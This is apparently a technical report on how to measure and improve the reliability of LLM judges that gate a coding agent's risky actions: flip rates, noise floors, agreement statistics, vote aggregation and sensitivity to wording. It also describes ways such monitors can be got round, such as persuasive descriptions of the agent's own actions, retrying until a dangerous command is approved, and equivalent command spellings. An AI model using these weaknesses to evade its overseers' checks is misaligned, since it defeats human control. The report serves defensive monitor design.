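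Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, measured the effect of irrelevant features more directly. They recorded which of two MT-Bench answers a judge preferred, had another model rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering without changing its facts, and then asked the judge again. The flip rate is the share of cases in which the judge's preference reversed. In a second test, both answers followed every formatting instruction and differed only in style, so the correct verdict was a tie.

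| Judge | Flip rate, singly | Flip rate, in pairs | Correct ties, singly | Correct ties, in pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 9.3% | 32.8% | 84.6% | 2.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 8.8% | 37.8% | 93.2% | 3.2% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10.2% | 38.0% | 86.5% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 8.9% | 32.3% | 88.0% | 7.3% |

The flip rate averaged about 35% for comparisons and 9% for single scores, and the larger models did no better than the small ones. A judge that gives nearly everything the same score would also have a low flip rate, which may partly explain the low rate for single scores. It can't be the full explanation, because single scores still identified the better answer about as often as before when one answer broke a formatting instruction and sounded more assertive, while comparisons got much worse. All four judges are now old, and the study left out GPT models.

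An agent's own description of its action could influence a rater in the way an assertive tone does. For example, an agent might describe a force-push as "Safely sync the cleaned-up history, as agreed", although the command is the same. No study here tested whether such wording changes comparisons of tool calls, but a developer who uses comparisons has good reason to show the rater the commands without the agent's description.

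A judge that has to choose between two answers will pick a winner even when it rates them almost equally. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare 29 pairs of good answers 50 times each and score every answer separately. The average scores of the two answers in a pair differed by only 0.19 or 0.36 points out of 10, depending on the judge, and 13.6% of the verdicts went against the same judge's majority verdict. The test was small and used deliberately close pairs, but it shows that a log full of verdicts like "A is riskier" can come from a rater that considers A and B about equally safe.

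Researchers disagree about which method is better. *Who can we trust?* (2026) still describes pairwise comparisons as more stable and closer to human judgment than absolute scores, citing work from 2023 and 2024. That seems right for ordinary texts of differing quality but wrong for texts polished to win the comparison, which an agent influenced by a planted instruction may produce.

### When the comparisons form a cycle

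Suppose a rater judges deleting the build folder riskier than installing a package, because deletion is permanent. It judges the package riskier than the force-push, because the package contains strangers' code, and the force-push riskier than the deletion, because it affects colleagues. Each judgment has a sensible reason, but together they are intransitive. They form a cycle, so no set of scores can reproduce them. The Bradley-Terry model would give all three actions the same score, since each won once and lost once, and the cycle would look like a tie.

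Xu and colleagues found intransitive judgments in 4% of cases when GPT-4-Turbo compared answers from three models of clearly different ability, and in 8% when the models were close. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was 21% to 23% in both cases, barely better than the 25% that random choices would produce. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which uses long answers to questions, reports rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. Newer models aren't automatically more coherent, although the studies count violations differently, so their rates aren't strictly comparable.

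Even a low rate of intransitivity produces many cycles in a large set. Twenty actions contain 1,140 groups of three, so at a 5% rate about 57 of them would be intransitive. *Back to Blackwell* (2026) found that cycles became frequent as the number of answers grew. Asking about one checklist item at a time, instead of the whole checklist, reduced them but didn't eliminate them. This fits the example above, in which the rater changed its criterion from pair to pair. Asking only which action is more likely to lose data permanently should help, but some cycles will probably remain.

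Wang, Zhang and Choi found that judges' comparisons became more accurate but also more intransitive (for example, ranking A over B, B over C and C over A) when the judges reasoned in writing first. Single scores can't form such cycles because numbers always have an order, but that order can still be wrong.

A team can measure how inconsistent a model's comparisons are before relying on the ranking they produce. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) counts the smallest number of verdicts that would have to change to produce a consistent order, which is one for the cycle of three actions. Xu and colleagues ranked chatbots by how often each beat a fixed baseline model, and found that the ranking changed with the baseline. Comparing every pair of models and fitting Bradley-Terry scores to the results raised the rank correlation with a ranking based on human votes from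 95.0% to 96.4%. A gate that compares each new action with only one reference action has the same weakness, so it should use several.

### Choosing among alternatives and gating a single action

Comparisons are most useful when an agent has several ways to do one job. To undo a bad commit on a shared branch, it could rewrite the history and force-push, do the same with `--force-with-lease`, which blocks the push if a colleague has pushed in the meantime, or run `git revert`, which adds a new commit that reverses the old one. On a coarse scale, all three might be rated 3. Comparing them would bring out the differences that matter here, and takes three pairs, or six queries. The actions should be compared only two at a time, because when Tripathi and colleagues had Llama-3 models rank three answers at once, replacing one answer reversed the order of the other two in 7% to 17% of cases.

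The winner still has to pass the gate. The least risky of three ways to delete customer records deletes customer records.

Absolute rating is the better default for gating a single action. It takes one query, it lets the model answer that an action is harmless, and its result doesn't depend on which other actions are in the set. Comparisons with reference actions can serve as a second check on ratings near the threshold, where a few extra queries add little overhead and a coarse scale is least helpful. Comparisons are also a reasonable way to build and order the reference set, because a team does that once and can investigate every cycle by hand.

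Comparisons can also help train a judge that rates actions singly. *Counterfactual Pairwise Augmentation Improves Small Pointwise LLM Judges* (2026) describes small judges that check each step an agent takes. The researchers made additional pairs from their single training examples and trained the judge on both. This raised its macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives every class equal weight, by 2.5 points to 90.4. The trained judge still checks steps one at a time, so each step still takes one query.

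## Measuring variation between runs and between models

The simplest stability test is to have the rater rate exactly the same action again. How much the ratings vary between these runs is called the noise floor. A developer should measure it first, because the results of every later test have to be compared with it. If 5% of the gate's decisions change on a plain rerun, a new prompt wording that changes 6% has had almost no effect. Most of the evidence comes from models that rated text, although one study covers judgments of agents' actions.

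### Why temperature zero still gives different answers

Identical requests often get different ratings even at a temperature of zero, where the software always picks the token with the highest score. This happens because computers round the result of every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 because the 1 is lost in rounding, while 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 gives 1. A model's scores come from very long sums that are rounded in this way.

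A provider's server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and the order in which its software adds numbers depends on the size of the batch. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that even when the calculation is repeatable for a given batch, a user can see different results because the request is processed in a different batch each time. Fixing the random seed doesn't help, since the differences don't come from random draws. They affect only the last digits of the tokens' scores, so they change the chosen token only when the top two scores are close, according to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026). But if the rater writes an explanation before its rating, one changed word early on can lead to a different explanation and a different rating.

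*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) compared token probabilities across graphics processors and batch sizes and found negligible variation for probabilities near 0 or 1, but significant variation between 0.2 and 0.8. The noise therefore falls mainly on borderline actions. A directory listing should be rated 1 every time, while the rating for a force-push that the model could rate either 3 or 8 may change between runs.

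Lowering the temperature still reduces flips considerably. On the close pairs of answers that Yagubyan used, going from a temperature of 1 to 0 cut GPT-4o-mini's flip rate from 13.3% to 2.8% and GPT-4.1-mini's from 13.9% to 7.9%. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports a similar pattern for refusals of harmful requests, where Llama 3.1 8B's flip rate was 23.6% at temperature 1 and 5.1% at 0.

A team that runs its own rater can reduce variation between runs further. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) notes that serving software has begun to adopt calculations whose results don't depend on the batch. The number format also matters. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), instability was typically six or seven times as large with BF16, a common 16-bit format, as with FP16, which keeps more digits. But neither remedy makes a borderline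 rating more accurate. The force-push would get the same rating every time, but tiny differences between the scores would still determine which rating it got.

### How often the decision flips

For a single action, the flip rate between runs is the share of pairs of runs that lead to different decisions. If k of R runs put the action above the threshold, that share is

k × (R − k) / (R × (R − 1) / 2)

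A force-push that exceeds the threshold in 3 of 10 runs has a flip rate of 21/45, or 47%. The rater's flip rate is the average over all actions.

*Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) measured variation between runs for four model judges. The judges compared chatbot answers with a reference answer, ten times each, at temperature zero and with the model version fixed.

| Judge | Flip rate, Arena-Hard questions | Flip rate, AlpacaEval 2 questions |
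|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |

The judges all ran on the same cloud platform, yet their flip rates differ by a factor of about 40, so a team can't rely on a noise floor measured on another model. Most verdicts never changed between runs. Gemini's verdicts changed on 12.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons, and on those, 39.6% of the pairs of runs disagreed, which gives its overall flip rate of 4.94%. The share of disagreeing pairs on such items was between 34% and 40% for every judge, so the judges differed mainly in how many items their verdicts changed on.

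More runs are more likely to reveal a change in a rater's answer, so two raters are comparable only if both have had the same number of runs. An action that exceeds the threshold in 5% of runs will show no flip in 60% of ten-run tests. A provider might also answer a repeated request from stored results, which would make the rater look more consistent than it is. Ayyagari suggests preventing this by adding a meaningless random string to each request, but did not do so and therefore treats the measured rates as lower bounds.

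### Variance within and between actions

When the ratings are numbers, a developer can also measure how much they vary between runs. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) used a judge model to score 30 chatbot replies for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with the user. The judge scored each reply five times at each of three temperatures. The standard deviation of a reply's scores averaged 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. The mean of the five scores ordered the replies equally well at every temperature, but a gate that rates each action only once can't use such a mean.

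Ratings in a log vary because the actions differ and because the rater doesn't repeat itself exactly. The within-action variance is the average variance of repeated ratings of one action. The between-action variance is the variance of the actions' long-run average ratings. The intraclass correlation is the share of the total that comes from differences between actions:

ICC = between-action variance / (between-action variance + within-action variance)

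Suppose a rater rates the five example actions three times each on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Action | Ratings | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing a directory | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Deleting a build folder | 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Installing a package | 3, 4, 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Force-pushing to a shared branch | 5, 6, 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Dropping a production table | 9, 9, 9 | 9 | 0 |

The within-action variance is 3/5 = 0.6. The five means have a variance of 9.3, of which noise in the means accounts for 0.6/3 = 0.2. That leaves a between-action variance of 9.1, so the intraclass correlation is 9.1/(9.1 + 0.6) = 0.94.

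Despite this high intraclass correlation, a gate that stops everything rated 6 or more still lets the force-push run one time in three. The correlation also depends heavily on which actions are in the test. Without the directory listing and the production table, the within-action variance is 1, the between-action variance is 2 and the correlation falls to 0.67, although the rater is the same. A test set full of obvious cases will therefore make a rater look reliable. For someone building a gate, the standard deviation of repeated ratings for actions near the threshold is more useful than the correlation.

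The intraclass correlation also can't detect a mistake the rater makes every time, so Rater A from the opening example would score a perfect 1.

### Why percent agreement misleads

Suppose two runs each flag 50 of 1,000 actions, and 30 actions are on both lists. The runs agree on 960 actions, or 96%. But two runs that each flagged 50 actions at random would agree on about 90.5%, because 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, use the same 95-to-5 split to argue for Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance:

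α = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for random answers, and researchers commonly ask for at least 0.8. In the example, alpha is 1 − 4/9.5, or about 0.58.

Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open models three times with identical prompts and settings. When the models judged whether a summary matched its article, alpha was 0.33 for Llama 3.1, 0.63 for a small version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.79 for Qwen3-32B. When they chose the better of two chatbot conversations, alpha was 0.27, 0.51 and 0.56 respectively, and even Qwen3 gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time. These models are old, and they sampled their answers instead of running at temperature zero, so current raters should do better.

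Alpha can mislead in the other direction. When nearly every item has the same label, chance agreement is so high that a few disagreements bring alpha close to zero. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026), models judged the same chatbot replies in six languages. Command-A's safety verdicts matched across languages 98.67% of the time, but its alpha was 0.09. A translation changes more than a rerun does, but skewed labels lower alpha in the same way. Since most of a coding agent's actions are harmless, a developer should also report the share of flagged actions that a second run flags again, which is 60% in the example above.

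### Repeated judgments of agents' actions

In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) ran the test closest to a gate. They cut off records of agents' work at a point where the agent faced a risky decision, and had various models write the next thought and action. Three judges then labelled 243 of these samples three times each at temperature zero. The table gives the share of samples that got the same label in all three runs.

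| Judgment | Samples | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How clearly the thought recognizes the risk (four levels) | 82 | 95.1% | 92.7% | 86.6% |
| Type of action, such as carrying out or refusing the request (six types) | 77 | 94.8% | 92.2% | 92.2% |
| Whether the action is safe | 84 | 98.8% | 94.0% | 97.6% |

The safety verdict changed between runs for one sample with Opus, five with GPT-5.4 and two with Gemini. When one of three yes-or-no verdicts differs, two of the three pairs of runs disagree, so the flip rates are about 0.8%, 4.0% and 1.6%, within the range that Ayyagari found for text.

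A gate's rater could be less consistent than this, because the safety judges also received a written explanation of the risk in each scenario. But the samples were chosen to include cases on which judges had disagreed, and judgments of routine actions should flip less often. The judges also chose labels, so the test provides little evidence of how much a 1 to 10 rating would vary.

Other safety studies also found little variation at temperature zero. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) had 11 older models judge which of two replies was safer. For most of the models, hardly any verdicts changed between runs, though 3.1% to 5.7% changed for Llama 3 70B, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026) reports very small standard deviations when a judge rescored identical outputs three times. But those figures seem to describe each tested model's average score, which can stay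 the same even when individual scores change. In Ayyagari's study, Gemini ranked the same five chatbots highest in all ten runs, although about 5% of its individual verdicts flipped between runs.

The judges in *AURA-Eval* were much more consistent than accurate. Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini matched the final human labels on 77.4%, 72.6% and 73.8% of the safety samples. They were wrong on roughly a quarter of samples but changed their verdicts on at most 6%, so most of their mistakes must recur on every run, and rerunning the same judge can't correct those.

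### Disagreement between models

Switching to a different model usually changes far more decisions than rerunning the same one. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had six models classify 300 requests, on topics such as financial advice and automated decisions, as safe, dual-use or unsafe. Llama-3.3-70B classified 80.9% as safe, and Gemma-3-27B 12.7%. Gemma classified most of the rest as dual-use, so much of the gap comes from where the models draw the line between safe and dual-use. The models were closer on requests about violence and crime, where each classified fewer than 10% as safe.

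Some of this disagreement is about what "safe" means. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most replies to the first group of requests unsafe, on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice in regulated fields. The other judges evidently applied a different standard. A precisely defined outcome, such as lost commits within seven days, should remove that part of the disagreement, though the models could still disagree about how likely it is.

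Models also use numeric scales differently. In Ayyagari's tests, four judge models scored the same chatbot answers from 1 to 10, and their averages ranged from 7.64 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 9.58 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A threshold that suits one model could be almost two points off for another. Rankings also differ, even between successive versions of one model. When Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 ranked ten chatbots on Arena-Hard, they disagreed on the order of about 5 of the 45 pairs, although some answers had been cut off at a length limit and the judges may have treated those differently.

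Disagreement between models can help a gate identify less reliable ratings. Shang and colleagues also compared the verdicts of five judges with the human labels. All five agreed about an action's safety on 38 of 84 samples, and their verdict matched the human label on 37 of those. On the other 46, the majority verdict matched on 29 (63%). A gate could therefore act on unanimous ratings and send disputed actions to a person, though this requires several requests per action.

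### Combining several ratings

A developer can combine ratings by taking their mean, median or maximum, or by a majority vote on whether the action's risk exceeds the threshold. With an odd number of ratings, the median and the majority vote give the same decision, because the median is above the threshold exactly when more than half of the ratings are.

Averaging ratings works well when their errors are independent. Suppose an error-free rating for an action would be 5.5, the threshold is 6, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A single rating exceeds the threshold 31% of the time. The mean of nine independent ratings has a standard deviation of 1/√9, or about 0.33, so it exceeds the threshold only 7% of the time.

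Errors are rarely independent, because the raters share a prompt, the same facts about the action and often the same model. If σ² is the variance of one rating's error and ρ is the correlation between any two errors, the variance of the mean error of n ratings is

σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ) / n)

With a correlation of 0.5, the mean of nine ratings has a standard deviation of about 0.75, and it still exceeds the threshold 25% of the time. An unlimited number of ratings would reduce this only to 24%.

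The maximum and the vote have quite different effects. The table shows how often the gate would stop three kinds of action if five runs were independent.

| Rule | Harmless action that exceeds the threshold in 5% of runs | Dangerous action that exceeds it in 70% | Dangerous action that exceeds it in 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rating | 5% | 70% | 30% |
| Majority of five | 0.1% | 84% | 16% |
| Maximum of five | 23% | 99.8% | 83% |

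Voting makes the rater's usual verdict more likely to be the final one. This removes most false alarms, but it also makes the gate less likely to catch a danger that the rater flags in only a minority of runs. Using the maximum rating catches such a danger most of the time, but it would stop about 2,260 of 10,000 harmless actions like the one in the table, compared with 500 for a single run. A higher threshold could prevent some of these false alarms.

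Because ratings vary between runs, an agent that can retry after each refusal may eventually get a dangerous command approved. If each rating independently has a 95% chance of stopping the command, at least one of five attempts gets through 23% of the time. Storing the first decision and reusing it for the same command in the same situation removes the benefit of retrying.

Some direct evidence supports voting. When Haldar and Hockenmaier took the majority of three runs on the summary task, accuracy rose from 59.1% to 61.4% for Llama 3.1, from 69.8% to 72.3% for the DeepSeek model and from 79.4% to 80.6% for Qwen3. Turning off sampling by setting the temperature to zero lowered accuracy by only 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2 points, no more than the ordinary variation between single runs, although they conclude that it makes the judges less accurate. A developer who collects only one rating therefore has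 little reason to avoid temperature zero for the sake of accuracy.

### Errors that the raters share

Using different models should make errors less correlated than rerunning one model, but the gain can be small. In *AURA-Eval*, the majority of five judges from three companies labelled 66 of the 84 safety samples correctly (78.6%), one more than Claude Opus 4.6 did alone. The five judges were individually right about 74% of the time. If their mistakes had been independent and all samples equally hard, the majority would have been right about 89% of the time.

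The three-judge panel that Shang and colleagues chose for their main results was right on 74.7% of samples across all three kinds of judgment, excluding ten samples on which all three judges gave different labels. Its best member, Gemini, was right on 74.1%. Counting the ten excluded samples as errors would lower the panel's accuracy to about 72%, below Gemini's. The panel may still be useful, mainly for showing which actions the judges disagree on, since a gate could send those to a person.

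Combining ratings can't correct an error that every rater makes. Most of the judges that Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant tested preferred a reply that opened with an apology, even when the unsafe text after it was unchanged. Panels of several models reduced this bias but didn't eliminate it. For a coding agent, the shared error is likely to come from missing information. If no rater can see that a production table's backup failed last night, they will all underestimate the damage from dropping the table. The mean, the median and the vote will then be too low, and so will the maximum unless one rater happens to err in the other direction.

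A rater from the same company as the agent might also be too lenient, which matters when an agent rates its own actions. Shang and colleagues checked for this by replacing the judge that came from the same company as the tested model. The share of actions rated safe changed by at most 2.0 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically detectable. This is reassuring, but the other two judges on the panel could outvote a lenient one, so the result is less informative about an agent that is the only rater of its own actions.

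Giving the raters different evidence may reduce shared errors more than adding more models that read the same prompt. For example, one rater could see the command and the user's request, while another sees which files the command deleted in a sandbox. No study in this report measured how much this lowers the correlation between raters' errors. A team can estimate that correlation from actions with known outcomes by comparing how often both raters miss the same harmful action with the product of their separate miss rates.

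## Testing sensitivity to wording and format

A model may give a command the same risk rating on every rerun but a different rating when the command is written another way. For example, `git push --force origin main` and `git push origin +main` have the same effect, because a plus sign before the branch name also forces the push. If a gate stops one and runs the other, its decision depends on how the command is written.

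A wording test changes text that shouldn't affect the risk and checks whether the rating stays the same. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. *Semantic Invariance in Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the tester specifies how the outputs for several inputs should relate, rather than the correct output for each. This suits risk ratings, because two ways of writing the same force-push command should get the same rating even if nobody knows how often force-pushes cause harm. Ordinary rewording doesn't test whether an attacker could find wording that fools the rater.

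### Changing one text at a time

A rater may read the action, the agent's stated reason for it and the rating instructions. If a developer rewords all of these at once and the rating changes, the developer can't tell which rewording caused it. Each test should therefore reword one text and leave the others unchanged.

| Text | Original | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Action | `rm -rf build/` | `rm --recursive --force build/` |
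| Stated reason | "The old build files cause the error, so I will delete them." | "I will delete the old build files, because they cause the error." |
| Rating instructions | "State the probability that this action permanently destroys data." | "How probable is it that this action destroys data permanently? State the probability." |

Agents phrase commands and reasons differently from task to task, so sensitivity to their wording makes a gate inconsistent in daily use. The instructions change only when a developer edits them, so sensitivity to their wording causes trouble mainly after an edit, when a threshold chosen for the old wording may no longer suit the new one. The same applies to changes of format, such as a different separator between fields or renamed scale levels.

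### Equivalent commands and changed consequences

A command can be rewritten without changing its effect, but rewording an English sentence usually changes its meaning at least slightly. A program's documentation often lists a short and a long form of the same flag, and a developer can confirm that they match by running the command with each form on a separate copy of a project and comparing the results. This check is useful because some versions of `rm` accept only the short flags.

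A rater that gives every action a 3 would get a perfect score on a test that uses only equivalent commands. The test also needs pairs in which a small edit changes the command's consequences and should therefore change the rating.

| Original | Same effect | Different effect |
|---|---|---|
| `ls -a` | `ls --all` | `ls -a > report.txt` overwrites the report |
| `rm -rf build/` | `rm --recursive --force build/` | `rm -rf .git/` deletes the local project history |
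| `npm install express` | `npm i express` | `npm install --ignore-scripts express` doesn't run the package's installation scripts |
| `git push --force origin main` | `git push origin +main` | `git push origin main` fails if it would overwrite colleagues' commits |

The last two edits make the action safer, so the rating should fall. The test needs edits in both directions because a model that raises its rating whenever a command looks unfamiliar would do well if every edit made the action riskier. The developer should know in advance which way each edit should move the rating, and count how often it moves that way by more than it does on a rerun.

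Context can change the consequences too. If the prompt adds that nobody else uses the branch, the rating for the force-push should fall, but it may not. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) tested 13 LLM judges in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*. They found that the judges could learn from new information but were unlikely to change an evaluation when the context or the definition of safety went against their prior view. A rater like that would look stable if it were tested only on paraphrases.

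### Checking that a paraphrase preserves meaning

To test sensitivity to the wording of the stated reason and the instructions, the developer has to paraphrase them, usually with a language model. If a paraphrase changes the meaning, a different rating may be correct.

*AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows one way to check that rewording preserves meaning. The benchmark measures whether agents still make the right tool call when somebody rewords the user's request or a tool's description. The researchers prompted the paraphrasing model to preserve details such as names, numbers and technical terms. They then sampled 50 pairs of original and altered text for each of four kinds of change and had GPT-5.4 score how well each pair matched. A score of 5 meant identical intent and information, 3 meant that a parameter or constraint had become ambiguous, and 1 meant that the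 intent was lost.

| Text changed | Pairs scored | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| User's request, with typing errors | 50 | 4.94 |
| User's request, paraphrased | 50 | 5.00 |
| Tool description, paraphrased | 50 | 4.98 |
| Parameter description, paraphrased | 46 | 4.72 |

No pair scored 2 or less. One of the lowest-scoring examples, a paraphrased set of parameter descriptions that got a 3, changed "standard deviation" to "variance measure" and a hotel's "location" to its "address". These changes hardly matter if the agent still calls the right tool, but a risk rating can depend on a single word. "Delete the old build files" and "delete the old files" would probably score well for general similarity, even though the second covers far more files.

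A developer who borrows this audit should therefore reject every pair that scores below 5 and have people read a sample. Finding no bad pairs in a sample of 50 is still compatible with a bad-pair rate of up to 6%, by the 3/n rule for events that haven't occurred. The scoring model may also miss the same distinctions as the model that wrote the paraphrases.

Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) used a stricter check in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, where three human annotators compared each rewritten safety policy with the original on six points: how strongly it forbids something, what it covers, its exceptions, its burden of proof, its default verdict and its implied threshold. A similar list for an agent's stated reason might cover what the agent will change, how much of it, whether the user asked for the change and how certain the agent is.

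### Three results to compare with the noise floor

The rater rates every version, and rates the original several times to establish the noise floor. The developer then compares the average rating, the ranking of the actions and the gate's decisions. All three comparisons are necessary because one result can change while another stays the same.

In the following invented example, the rater gives an action the same rating on every rerun, and the gate stops actions rated 6 or more. Both rewordings of the instructions keep the original meaning.

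| Action | Original | Rewording A | Rewording B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing a directory | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Deleting a build folder | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Installing a package | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Force-pushing to a shared branch | 6 | 5 | 7 |
| Dropping a production table | 9 | 8 | 10 |
| Mean | 4.6 | 3.8 | 6.0 |

The five actions are in the same order in every column, so a rank correlation would be 1. But each rewording changes one of the five decisions. The force-push runs only under rewording A, and the package installation waits only under rewording B.

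The mean can be misleading in the same way. If a rewording raised the build folder's rating from 3 to 6 and lowered the force-push's rating from 6 to 3, the mean would stay at 4.6, but both decisions would flip.

To separate the effect of wording from ordinary noise, Weng and colleagues subtract one flip rate from the other:

excess flip rate = flip rate after rewording − flip rate between identical reruns

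Both rates have to compare one run with one other run. If an action is counted whenever at least one of ten paraphrases flips the decision, the count will be higher simply because the rater has ten chances to change its answer. Test size also matters. Weng and colleagues calculated that 300 records would give them a better than 85% chance of detecting an excess of five points.

The harness may fail to read some ratings. In one study, parsing failures reduced the usable records for Gemini 3 Flash from 300 to 245. A developer should count these failures separately, because a gate that sends unreadable ratings to a person will produce extra reviews for reasons unrelated to the model's risk rating.

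### Sensitivity to the instructions

Early work found that prompt format can have a very large effect on accuracy. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, built a grammar that generates equivalent formats by changing separators, spacing, capitalization and the numbering of options. They tried ten formats on each of 53 classification tasks. The median gap between the best and worst formats was 7.5 accuracy points, and the largest gap for LLaMA-2-13B was 76 points. A format that worked well for one model often didn't work well for another, so no format was good for models in general.

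Those models are long out of date, and many of them had learned only to continue text. Weng and colleagues also cite later work showing that crude scoring methods can exaggerate sensitivity to prompts. For example, a scoring program that accepts only one form of an answer will mark a correct answer wrong if the model writes it differently. Sclar and colleagues got the figures above by comparing the probabilities of the valid answers, so this problem doesn't explain them. When they instead checked whether the model's written answer matched the correct one, the gaps were larger.

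A current model can still be sensitive to wording. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 prompts with the same definition of harm and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge six models' replies to 400 harmful requests with each prompt. Claude judged between 13.3% and 37.5% of DeepSeek V3's replies harmful, depending on the prompt. Rewording alone moved the share by up to 20.1 percentage points among prompts with the same structure and kind of role description. One group of prompts, which in some versions called the judge a "seasoned content safety specialist", consistently led Claude to judge more replies harmful.

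The order of the six models stayed mostly the same between prompts, with an average Kendall's τ of 0.89. The invented table shows the same pattern, in which the level changes but the order doesn't. Changes in level are tolerable in a benchmark that only ranks models, but not in a gate with a fixed threshold.

Zhang's result probably overstates how much prompt wording affects risk ratings of commands. Much of the change came from replies about copyright, which shifted by 39.6 points. No other category shifted by more than 5.4, and cybercrime shifted by 3.5. People also disagree about whether a close paraphrase of a protected text is harmful, so the prompts may have left more room for judgment on copyright. Zhang didn't have independent annotators confirm that the prompts were equivalent, and didn't test which prompt was most accurate.

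The setup in the study by Weng and colleagues is closer to a gate because the judges read records of agents' work. The judges were GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek V3.2, and they decided whether each record complied with a written safety policy. The researchers changed the policy's grammar, replaced words with synonyms, or moved exceptions into a separate section at the front. They also switched between strict and lenient policies, which should change verdicts. For instance, one switch was from forbidding "any violation" to forbidding only clear and significant ones.

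The equivalent rewrites flipped up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond the rerun rate. Moving the exceptions caused the most flips for three of the four judges. Switching from the strict to the lenient policy changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, almost all in the expected direction. That is at least three times as many as the worst equivalent rewrite changed, so the results for this switch don't support Weng and colleagues' conclusion that judges respond about as strongly to meaningless changes as to meaningful ones. Still, an excess of 9 points is too large for a gate if its developer expects to tidy up the instructions without retesting them.

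They also separated clear cases from ambiguous ones, using records that human annotators had labelled under both a strict and a lenient standard. For the four judges, 18% to 43% of the flips were on clear cases under equivalent rewrites. The figure for the larger GPT-5.6 Sol was 31%, but rewording didn't raise its overall flip rate above the noise floor, so ordinary variation between runs may account for these flips. A result from one frontier model on 200 records doesn't show that the problem has gone away, but it suggests that a stronger rater is worth testing before a developer builds elaborate corrections.

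### Sensitivity to the style of what is rated

Studies that reword the rated text mostly use chatbot replies. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite 100 replies, half of them harmful, as bullet points, as news and as a story. People who labelled the rewritten replies without seeing the original labels agreed with those labels at least 99% of the time. The table shows the share of harmful replies that each judge called safe.

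| Judge | Original | Bullet points | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's judge | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% |
| LLaMA Guard 3 8B | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |

With 50 harmful replies, each one changes the miss rate by two percentage points, so the small differences mean little. The story style had a large effect on HarmBench's judge, which missed 12 more harmful replies. Its overall accuracy fell by only 8 points because it also wrongly flagged fewer harmless replies. LLaMA Guard missed almost no harmful replies in any style.

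To measure the effect of style, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had models judge which was safer, a reply or a copy with an irrelevant addition. The two are equally safe, so the correct answer is a tie. When the addition was an apology, the share of pairs in which GPT-4 Turbo chose the copy was 97 percentage points higher than the share in which it chose the original. The margin was 67 points for Claude 3 Haiku, while Command R favored the original by 49 points. Command R Plus was almost unaffected.

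The bias was much smaller when the judges compared replies from two different models. In that comparison, adding apologies to one model's replies changed GPT-4 Turbo's win rate for that model by 15 points. The first test exaggerates the practical effect because the replies in each pair were otherwise identical, so the judge had no other basis for choosing. Making a reply longer without changing its meaning shifted win rates by less than 2.5 points. Judges that agreed more with people weren't necessarily less sensitive to such additions, so a judge with a good accuracy score still needs a wording test.

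These judges are old, but their biases suggest what to test in an agent's stated reason. One version might begin "Sorry, I should have cleaned this up earlier" and another might leave out the apology. If the rating changes by more than the noise floor, the developer could leave the reason out of the prompt. That would also remove information about what the user asked for, so the harness would have to supply it from the user's own messages.

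Flips may be rare overall but frequent among dangerous actions. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, paraphrased texts and scored them with six guard models, which are small models that classify text as safe or unsafe. Fewer than 1% of the texts that a guard model had confidently called safe had a paraphrase that flipped the label, compared with 36% to 75% of those it had confidently called unsafe. The exact figures are doubtful, because the percentages suggest that the unsafe groups were very small, and one small model both wrote the paraphrases and checked their meaning. But the same problem could arise with a coding agent, whose actions are also mostly harmless. An overall flip rate would mainly reflect the actions that the gate allows, so developers should report separate rates for those it allows and those it stops.

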